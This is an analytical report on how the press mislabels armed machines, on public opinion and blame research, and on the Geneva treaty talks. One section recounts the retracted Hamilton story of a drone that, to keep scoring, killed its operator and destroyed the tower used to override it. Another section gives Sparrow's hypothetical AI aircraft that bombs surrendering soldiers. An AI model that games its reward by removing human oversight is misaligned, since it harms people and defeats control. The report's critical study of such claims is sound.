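A US Army notice requesting targeting software was worded so ambiguously that it led to a news story about killing machines. Common explanations for such mistakes are the use of the same words for different kinds of weapons, films about murderous robots, pressure to write headlines that attract readers, military secrecy, and sources who gain from making a weapon sound more independent than it is. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

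### Words that cover several machines

"Robot", "drone" and "AI" describe a machine's body or software, but none indicates who decides to strike. A reporter can therefore mislead people even when using these words correctly, as in calling the Dallas machine a robot or writing that the Absard gun used AI.

Pollsters have tried to prevent this confusion. *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, included definitions with every main question to "eliminate confusion". In the question printed in *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the polling company Ipsos explained that fully autonomous weapons were "different than current day 'drones' where humans select and attack targets". These precautions show that researchers expected people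 to confuse the weapons, which is weaker evidence than finding that they did. The Ipsos explanation is also out of date, since some drones in Ukraine now select targets.

In the coverage of Dallas, Absard, Lohatla, SWORDS and Libya, nearly all the errors made the machine sound more independent than the evidence showed. Ambiguous words alone should produce errors in both directions, including autonomous weapons described as remote-controlled. These cases became well known partly because of the alarming labels, so they are not a fair sample, but they suggest that something besides vocabulary leads reporters to overstate a machine's independence.

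### Films and the phrase "killer robots"

Films could lead reporters and the public to confuse the three kinds of weapon, because the robots in them usually act alone. When experts met at the UN in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Both examples come from *The SkyNet factor* (2014), a Good Authority article by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

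Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of stirring up such fears. Carpenter replied that the fears came first. Journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, and the campaign began in April 2013. When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared the hype would lead people to dismiss the subject as science fiction. They later adopted the phrase "killer robots" to deal with language they could not escape, and generally reserved the phrase for the press and the public.

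The Lohatla coverage supports her dates, since Gizmodo's "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk" appeared in October 2007, five and a half years before the campaign's launch. But campaigners could have reinforced a habit they did not start. In a post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, Carpenter herself accepted that their label seemed to affect media coverage.

In the same post she reported an experiment on whether the label also frightens people. In 2013 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for her about autonomous weapons. One question used "killer robots" for half of them and "autonomous weapons" for the other half. Another compared "lethal robots" with drier military language. The wording made almost no difference to their opinions.

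Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at Massachusetts, also studied the influence of films and summarised their results for Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans reported which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Overall, the two halves' opinions did not differ significantly, although the first half should have been more hostile if merely thinking of such films changed people's views. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

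The two sets of results seem to come from the same survey, so neither independently confirms the other. With 500 people in each half, a difference on a yes-or-no question would have to reach about six percentage points to stand out from chance, so the survey could easily have missed a smaller one. The survey is still good evidence against the claim that a frightening name created most of the opposition. Respondents who explained their opposition mostly gave moral reasons, such as the importance of human judgement.

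Young and Carpenter's experiments do not settle whether films cause confusion, because they measured approval of autonomous weapons. A person could oppose such weapons for careful reasons and still imagine a Terminator when reading about a remote-controlled police robot. Films clearly influence the pictures and jokes that editors choose, but their effect on what readers believe about a particular machine is unknown.

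### Who writes the headline

In Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You*, a columnist traced one article through several headlines. Defense One first published it as "Why America Wants Drones That Can Kill Without Humans". Its sister site, Quartz, reposted it as "The most secure drones will be able to kill without human controllers". Another site called it "Coming Soon, Lethal Autonomous Robots that Can Kill on Their Own Volition". The article itself mostly quoted experts who thought such weapons were a bad idea, and nobody in it said on the record that they wanted to use them.

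Carpenter points out that editors, rather than authors, normally choose headlines and pictures. Writers had often told her they were dismayed by the results. This helps explain why, in the Dallas coverage, a "killer robot" headline could appear above an article that described a remote-controlled machine.

Pictures can also mislead. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015) covered the Open Roboethics survey, which compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones. The article's illustration showed a missile hanging from a Predator drone, which is remotely operated.

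Editors probably choose alarming headlines to attract readers, but neither Carpenter nor the columnist measured whether such headlines do. The columnist's own mistakes also show that the desire for readers is not the whole explanation. In the column, the columnist admits to accidentally starting a "false urban legend" about armed ground robots aiming at soldiers, evidently the SWORDS story. The column then describes the Lohatla gun as a robotic turret of a kind that fires without an operator, and says that it killed nine "sailors". The dead were soldiers, and the crew had set the gun to manual. The columnist was arguing against scare stories at the time, so these errors look like a failure to check facts rather than an attempt to frighten anyone.

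### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which made it lose points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it. He presented this as something that had happened, saying "We were training it in simulation".

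According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, the society titled its published summary of his talk "Is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. On 1 June, Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* brought the story to a much larger audience.

Vice listed its corrections at the end of the article. At 8.37 that evening its editors put quotation marks around "kills" and added details to emphasise that nobody had died. At 12.55 a.m. they changed the story and headline because the Air Force had denied running such a simulation. They changed both again at 7.30 a.m., after Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

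Most of the blame belongs to Hamilton. He was in charge of AI testing, and he described the training in the past tense, using the word "we". An Air Force spokesperson said his remarks were "taken out of context", but the published quotations are long enough to make that a poor excuse. Vice asked part of the Air Force for comment and published before getting an answer. If it had waited until the next morning, it would have had both the denial and the retraction.

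Other outlets had already run similar stories. Channel 4 collected their headlines, including one from Insider about an AI drone that had tried to attack its operator, and reported that Vice's article had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Several outlets then published prominent corrections, such as Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, but traces of the first version remained. The War Zone's page, now titled *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, still has "went full terminator" in its web address. Vice's final headline, preserved in Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023), attributed the mistake to Hamilton but kept the words "AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test".

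The story was also unclear about the operator's role. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the operator gave the final "go/no go". If the drone had needed a "go" before each attack, it could not have scored after killing the operator. Hamilton's plot works only if the drone could attack unless the operator said no, which would put the human on the loop rather than in it. A reporter could have asked what the drone was supposed to do when it received no command. The answer would have clarified the human role, and asking might have revealed that there had been no test.

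### Secrecy and interested sources

Secrecy made little difference in the Hamilton case, because the Air Force replied within hours, but it did limit what outsiders could confirm. Full Fact wrote in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not verify exactly which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. It relied instead on the withdrawal of the story by its only source, which is a good reason to disbelieve the story.

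An error can last much longer when nobody with direct knowledge will talk, as one did after the Absard shooting. Secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why some errors persist than for why reporters make them.

Reporters also depend on sources with an interest in how autonomous a weapon appears, and those sources do not always exaggerate its autonomy. STM advertised the Kargu-2's autonomy but issued a denial after the UN report on Libya, so the same company may lead reporters to overstate a weapon's autonomy before a disputed attack and understate it afterwards.

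The digest that called the Absard gun "an autonomous weapon" shows that ambiguous words can cause this error on their own. Its author had no weapon to sell, and no headline writer had introduced the mistake. Headlines and self-interested sources can make such errors more common and more dramatic.

### What the opinion polls measured

Surveys of autonomous weapons can be a poor guide to whether the public is confused. An often-quoted survey by the Open Roboethics initiative found that 71% of respondents would rather their country use remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones. The online questionnaire was available in 14 languages and had 1,002 respondents from 54 countries. Anyone could take part and share the link, so the results describe only the people who found the survey, and Robohub overstated them by reporting a "global majority".

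The question was whether respondents would "support the use of LAWS [lethal autonomous weapons systems] over Remotely Operated Weapons Systems" if their country went to war. In the survey's definitions, an autonomous system would decide to use lethal force "without human input", while a remotely operated one "requires a person to make the decision". Seventy-one percent of respondents chose "No, I would not support LAWS to be used over ROWS". The other options were "yes", indifferent and unsure. Anyone who wanted neither weapon would also have had to choose "no", so the figure probably overstates the active preference for remote control. In a second question, 60% said they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones.

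Ipsos has used larger and better samples. It described autonomous weapons as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", distinguished them from current drones, and asked how people felt about using autonomous weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries were opposed (Amnesty International USA), compared with 61% in 26 countries in December 2018 (Human Rights Watch 2019). In the winter of 2020–21, Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries and found 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% undecided. Because the list of countries changed, the rise since 2017 may not reflect a change in opinion.

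The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the last two polls, and advocates cite the results to argue for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that the samples represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries. The question is reasonably neutral, and the majority is large enough that modest sampling errors would not reverse it.

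But these polls measure reactions to a weapon that the pollster has just described. If a respondent believes every military drone chooses its own targets, Ipsos corrects that belief before asking for an opinion, so the answer cannot reveal it. Both surveys also divide weapons into only two kinds, those that need a human decision and those that don't. They therefore cannot show whether people distinguish an autonomous drone from an automated gun that fires at incoming missiles.

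### Opinions that change with the description

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the update of the Pentagon's directive, tested how much opinions of autonomous weapons depend on how the weapons are described. He surveyed a non-representative convenience sample of Americans. Without further information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Other respondents read scenarios in which, for example, the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that such weapons offended the "public conscience", a standard mentioned in the laws of war.

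Carpenter objected, again on Duck of Minerva. She argued that his scenarios invited people to assume the weapons' advantages and never mentioned malfunctions or dead civilians. Such leading questions, she wrote, can get people to give almost whatever answer the researcher wants. She preferred to ask people how they felt and let them explain why in their own words.

In his reply, Horowitz said he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had used favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to test how firm that opposition was. Some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He also criticised open questions, since many people have no settled view to express, and someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

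Carpenter was right that largely favourable scenarios cannot predict where opinion would settle after a two-sided debate. Horowitz's explanation of his results is more relevant to confusion. If a sentence or two can change many people's answers, those people probably have no firm idea of what the weapons are like. A misleading headline might influence them as his scenarios did, although he did not test headlines.

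Later researchers have filled part of the gap Carpenter identified. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that included information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. This information affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more favourable overall.

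Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people more comfortable with autonomous weapons. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used representative surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who were familiar with AI were more likely to support self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and autonomous cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. The researchers had expected this exception, because people may feel they know these weapons from films and news without having any experience of them. This false familiarity could also make people slower to notice when a weapon is mislabelled, but the surveys did not measure that.

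### Military AI and AI in general

The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), compared six military uses of AI. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, to rate each use on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

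The last of these had the lowest support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People apparently care whether a human decides, at least when someone tells them clearly that no human will. This counts against the idea that the public merges the machines because it sees no important difference between them.

Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. A one-point rise in that belief went with a 0.45-point rise in support, compared with 0.17 for a more hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with support for the six uses combined. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits was a much stronger predictor there too.

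A person's opinion of AI in everyday life may therefore carry over to military software that works quite differently. People can merge systems in this way without making a factual mistake. Someone can know that Maven proposes targets and that a search drone attacks them, and still judge both by whether AI seems useful. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show that one attitude caused the other.

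Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people seem not to differentiate between most military uses of AI, but the wording of their survey items may be partly responsible. They class identifying targets as decision support and suggesting attack options as a use with a human in the loop. A person could make the decision in both cases, and neither description mentions a person. The item "An AI system controls drones that specifically disrupt enemy communications" is meant to describe autonomous use, but respondents could easily imagine an operator supervising the drones. Even the clearest item uses "automatically" for a system that might follow a simple rule or interpret its surroundings, so it does not separate automation from autonomy.

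### How to test for confusion

None of the questions quoted above asks people to work out who controlled a real weapon. Researchers could test this directly by giving people short news reports about machines such as the Dallas robot, a Patriot battery and the Zaporizhzhia drone, then asking who chose the target, when, and who could have stopped the strike. The possible answers should include "the report doesn't make this clear", which would be correct for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Researchers could then change a single word in the reports, such as "robot" or "autonomous", and see whether the answers changed.

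To measure confusion in the press, researchers would need to draw a random sample of articles about armed machines, record what each headline and text said about human control, and compare this with what was known on the day of publication. Analyses of news coverage are uncommon in the wider research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies in this field. Nearly 60% used surveys, and only 3.2%, or about eight studies, analysed news media.

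Researchers could use the corrections to Vice's story in an experiment, showing each version of the headline to a different group and asking whether anyone had died, whether a test had taken place, and whether the drone had needed permission to attack.

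## Whom people blame when an armed machine kills the wrong person

A false belief about who controlled a weapon can do the most harm after it kills the wrong person, when investigators, courts and voters decide whom to blame. Several parties could be legally responsible, and the extent of each one's responsibility depends on how the weapon worked.

### What the law can hold people responsible for

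No court can try a machine. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes two main ways to hold states and individuals to account instead. A state is responsible when its soldiers or other agents break the laws of war. Individuals can face prosecution for war crimes, but only for serious violations, and usually only if they acted with intent or knowledge.

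An operator who deliberately uses a weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime whether they steer it or send it to search for targets on its own. An operator who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter is usually not a war criminal. Lawyers disagree on whether recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk to civilians and attacking anyway, is enough for a war crime. The question matters more when users cannot fully predict what their weapon will do.

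Commanders are responsible for their own orders. They can also be guilty if they failed to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or should have known, their forces were committing. This doctrine, called command responsibility, is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, which a machine cannot do.

A manufacturer is more likely to be sued over a defective product than prosecuted, but even a lawsuit is difficult in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

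The table lists conduct that an inquiry could examine for each kind of weapon. Much of it would be carelessness rather than crime.

| Weapon | Operator | Commander | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Aiming at the wrong person | Ordering the attack on poor information | A fault that made the weapon ignore or distort a command |
| Automated | Switching it on in the wrong place, or not stopping it when there was time | Using it where harmless objects could set it off | A trigger that is too broad, or a part that breaks |
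| Autonomous | Setting the wrong area or type of target | Approving its use among civilians it could not recognise | Poor recognition software, or silence about its known limits |

The state may be responsible in every row of the table. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues that military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. Bo and colleagues are less confident, because it can be hard to establish that an unintended killing broke the law.

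### How a wrong label misdirects an inquiry

Suppose a soldier steers an armed robot down a street and shoots a shopkeeper with it. If the first reports call the robot autonomous, investigators may start by asking the manufacturer for its software and test results, even though they need to examine the soldier's decision. The opposite mistake can be worse for an individual. If a drone picked its own target but everyone calls it remote-controlled, the person who launched it may have to explain a choice they never made, while nobody questions the officer who set the search area.

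A competent investigator should discover the error once they have the weapon's records. Bo and colleagues point out that digital logs could make it easier to trace a decision to a person, though software that nobody can interpret would make it harder. But an early label can affect which records people preserve and which witnesses they interview first. The public may also keep believing that label, because they rarely see the logs.

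### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think an inquiry could get every fact right and still find nobody to blame. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace this idea to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias. He argued from the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. For example, a careful driver is blameless if the car loses a wheel through a fault the driver could not have foreseen. He thought the users and designers of machines that learn could be in the same position, because the machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. Blaming the machine also makes little sense, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

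In 2007 Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argued that neither the programmer nor the commander controlled this decision, and that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also argued that nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, he concluded that armed forces should not use such weapons.

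The obvious reply is that somebody chose to deploy the aircraft. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) argues that armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels, and that a weapon's creators and its users' military and civilian superiors can share the blame for what it does. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains the legal doctrine of "innocent agency", which covers people who act through others. Under this doctrine, an adult who gets a small child to steal is the thief, and a commander who used an autonomous weapon to kill prisoners could be guilty in the same way.

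But innocent agency applies only if the commander wanted the crime to happen, and Sparrow's commander did not. The broader reply, that deploying a weapon means accepting its risks, is convincing for risks a commander could foresee. Someone who sends a drone to attack human shapes near a village is to blame if it kills a villager, even if they never saw the victim. A commander who has tested a weapon thoroughly, chosen an empty area and set a short time limit has a much better excuse if it does something nobody expected. One could hold commanders responsible for everything their machines do, but people may then feel that they are punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

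Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the gap already exists in practice. He argues that the International Criminal Court requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their drone kills someone unforeseeably while it is out of contact. He asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators had selected a category of target rather than a specific victim.

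Zaporizhzhia, though, is a poor example of the gap. People sent the drone to a petrol station, and if the station had no military use, deliberately directing an attack at it could be a crime regardless of who was nearby. An inquiry could judge that choice without knowing what the software did. The test near Bakhmut is closer to Sparrow's case, because the drones selected their own victims within an area. But the people who launched them wanted to kill whoever was there, so they could hardly claim the deaths were beyond their control. The gap arises only when people take care and the weapon still acts unpredictably, and none of the killings described so far clearly met both conditions.

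### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

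In three cases, the operators closest to the weapon largely escaped public blame. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had little time and little to go on except the computer's classification, so they seem ideal candidates to take the blame for its error. But Central Command cleared them, and the British board of inquiry attributed the shootdown to many causes. At Lohatla, the defence minister pointed to the manufacturer, and after the Minab strike, journalists blamed AI in headlines.

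That is some evidence against a general rule, but armed forces ran the first two inquiries and had reasons to protect their own soldiers. Elish's idea may fit better where the operator works for a company that would rather lose an employee than a product. Her claim that operators take more blame than they deserve is also hard to test, because one must first decide how much they deserve.

### Blaming a robot for a girl's death

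Psychologists have tested how the public assigns blame by giving people short invented stories, or vignettes. They often report a difference between two groups as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between the groups' averages by the typical spread of answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) reports three experiments with internet users in North America and Britain. In the first, 145 people read about accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings, then rated the device's blame on a seven-point scale. Some stories blamed nobody and called the device, for instance, "an autonomous fabrication robot", while others called it "a fabrication machine". The robot label raised the blame rating by 0.29 points in this experiment and by 0.35 in a second, with 143 people.

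In both experiments, people also thought the "autonomous robots" had more agency, meaning a capacity to plan and control what they do, and this seemed to explain much of the extra blame. A label alone can therefore make people blame a machine slightly more. The experiments changed two words at once, so it is unclear whether "autonomous" or "robot" caused the increase. The label did not excuse the manager responsible for safety in the first experiment, whom people blamed about as much either way.

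In the third experiment, 282 people read that an officer had ordered an operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. The robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a teenage girl died. Half of the participants read a version in which the robot had better sensors, better recognition of people and less human oversight.

Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more than the simpler one, 3.53 against 2.95 (*d* = 0.33). Both averages are below 4, the neutral point, so people on average leaned against blaming either robot. The officer scored about 5 in both versions. The operator scored 4.90 with the simpler robot and 4.73 with the more sophisticated one, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect a modest fall in the operator's blame.

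The University of Essex publicised the work in a press release titled *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024). The release opened by contrasting "advanced killer robots" with "military machines", which merges the third experiment with the first two. It also left out that people blamed the humans considerably more than the robot.

### A pilot, a drone and an AI

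*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. In each version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decides either to launch the missile or to cancel the strike. The 720 participants, recruited online, each read one version.

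Malle and colleagues excluded participants who denied that the machine could be a moral agent. These made up 51% of those reading about the drone and 29% of those reading about the AI. The remaining participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike (*d* = 0.28) and slightly less for launching it (*d* = 0.16). They apparently saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, with less excuse for defying an approved plan and more for following it. A second study, with 549 people, found a similar pattern for the AI.

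In a third study, with 556 people, the researchers removed the word "autonomous" from every mention of the drone except the first. The difference between the drone and the pilot fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Malle and colleagues suggest that the drone seemed less independent of its commanders without the label, which is possible, but the evidence is weak. The comparable difference in the first study was only 0.22, for the drone and the AI combined, so the drop could easily be chance.

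These stories are about a deliberate choice with a known risk, not a machine that hits the wrong person by mistake. They are also weak evidence of whether the public blames machines in general, because about half the people who read about the drone in the first study thought blaming it made no sense.

### Error matters more to the public than responsibility

People may accept or reject a weapon for reasons largely unrelated to blame. Rosendorf and colleagues' *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) asked 999 American adults to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on insurgents in Nigeria. When given no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey, 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the remote-controlled one.

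Others read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Their odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times those of people who had read that the risks were equal. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, but that promise covered both drones, so it gave people little reason to switch.

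In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it was harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths when the drone was autonomous. This belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Many Americans thus seem to recognise something like Sparrow's problem when asked about it, but don't treat it as a reason to reject the weapon.

### Whether blame moves or grows

Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that when people partly blame a machine, they blame more parties without blaming its users less. Other results suggest that some of the blame shifts from the users to the machine.

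Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a vignette based on Sparrow's thought experiment, in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Half the participants read that the pilot was a man, and half that it was an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the man, with differences of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the man (*d* = 0.58 to 0.73). The average responsibility assigned to pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. One passage in the paper says that people partly excuse the commander when the pilot is an AI, but the paper's results show the reverse.

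Two other studies find that people place less blame on those who use a machine when it is more autonomous. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of the American public. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less if the drone was more autonomous. They also had less personal trust in the operator, although their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) compared human soldiers with soldiers who handed their duties to autonomous robots. People blamed the soldiers who used robots less, and blamed manufacturers and technology executives more.

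*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines cases in war, medicine and driving where a person and a machine both act independently. Across three studies, the 628 participants mainly blamed whichever had broken a rule. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

These results are fairly consistent if people judge each human by what that person did. Dawtry and Callan's officer and operator deployed the robot in both versions, so participants had little reason to excuse them when the robot was cleverer. In the studies where the operator was blamed less, the operator had given up a decision, and the blame moved to whoever had sent or built the machine. This counts against a strong version of the moral crumple zone, in which the operator's blame would stay the same however little control they had. A survey thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of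 and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, gives that version some support, since it found that people tended to blame the human regardless of the level of automation.

The effect of mislabelling a weapon on blame probably depends on what readers infer from the label. If they read the word "autonomous" but also learn that an officer fired the gun, they will probably blame the gun a little more than they would without the label, and the officer about the same. If they take the word to mean that no officer fired it, they may excuse the person most responsible.

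### From survey answers to inquiries, courts and elections

The researchers told their participants what had happened, but people often disagree about that after a real killing. No vignette shows how people would judge a case like the Kargu-2 in Libya, where no outsider knows who chose the targets. Survey volunteers also have only a few minutes and no career to protect, while inquiries can spend months on the facts and may include members of the force under investigation.

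The experiments apply even less to courts, where a judge has to apply tests of intent and knowledge, and a third of a point on a seven-point scale has no legal meaning. In a jury trial, a defence lawyer might stress the weapon's autonomy to make the accused seem less in control. The experiments suggest that this could work if jurors believed the accused had handed over the decision, but a prosecutor would argue the opposite.

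Voters, like survey participants, judge from short accounts. But the questionnaires usually named an officer, an operator or a company and asked how much each was to blame, while a headline may name only the AI. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a study of AI outside the military, Joo (2024) warns that organisations could use AI as a scapegoat, and Kneer and Christen worry that armed forces could do the same. Dawtry and Callan's participants kept blaming the officer however sophisticated the robot was, but they had read that an officer gave the order. Someone who reads that the "Pentagon Blames AI" for the deaths in Minab may not know that officers approved the target.

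## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Courts and inquiries decide whom to blame after a weapon has killed the wrong person, but a treaty could set rules beforehand about who must control a weapon and how closely. States have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014, and for much of that time they disagreed over what an autonomous weapon is. In September 2026 they settled on a wording, but in November they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

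### How the CCW makes decisions

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules for particular kinds of weapon. Supporters of new law want another protocol, on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years.

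Governments can also stall the talks without discussing weapons. *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that some states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure or have kept observers out. In 2017 the organisers cancelled a meeting of experts, ostensibly for lack of money, according to Wyatt.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

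### Definitions that cover too much or too little

A broad definition of autonomous weapons, such as the ICRC's, includes many that militaries have used for decades, including landmines, ships' anti-missile guns and Patriot batteries in automatic mode. Banning every weapon that meets the definition would require many countries to give up protection against incoming missiles, which few would agree to do.

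A narrow definition can exclude every weapon that exists. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Wyatt objects that this definition comes close to requiring self-awareness, and that no state is likely to want a weapon it cannot predict. A government could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy.

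Governments therefore have a reason to choose definitions that suit their own arsenals. When Wyatt wrote, only 19 countries publicly supported a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons, and even they defined "fully autonomous" differently.

### China's 2018 announcement

In April 2018 China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons. The news media covered the announcement widely, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at first treated it as a victory. But China had also listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant, which Wyatt sets out:

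- The weapon carries a payload big enough to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it is active.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Wyatt reads the list as requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics, which almost no weapon does. The Phalanx, an American ship's gun that shoots down missiles, is excluded because a supervisor can override it. The fourth characteristic is an inability to distinguish between targets. The laws of war already forbid such weapons, so the ban would mostly cover weapons that are already illegal.

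The drones in the test near Bakhmut would probably also have fallen outside China's ban. Their supplier says they searched an area alone, killed soldiers and could not be recalled, but nothing suggests that they kept learning new abilities after launch.

Wyatt sees the announcement as an attempt to influence the rules while leaving China free to develop its own weapons. That is plausible, but the list alone cannot prove a motive, and some officials may sincerely have worried most about machines that keep learning. Either way, the headline "China supports a ban" was accurate, but a reader who pictured a drone choosing its own victims would have wrongly thought China wanted to outlaw it.

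### Regulating human control

Many campaigners would rather start with the people using a weapon than with the type of machine. Their standard is "meaningful human control", a contested term for how much human judgement the use of force requires. The ICRC also used the term during the November conference, in the title of its public statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which called on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

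A rule about control does not need to define exactly where automation becomes autonomy. It could require the users of any weapon, whether it runs on simple instructions or learned software, to understand its likely effects and limit where they use it. A navy could keep its anti-missile guns as long as the crews had enough control over them.

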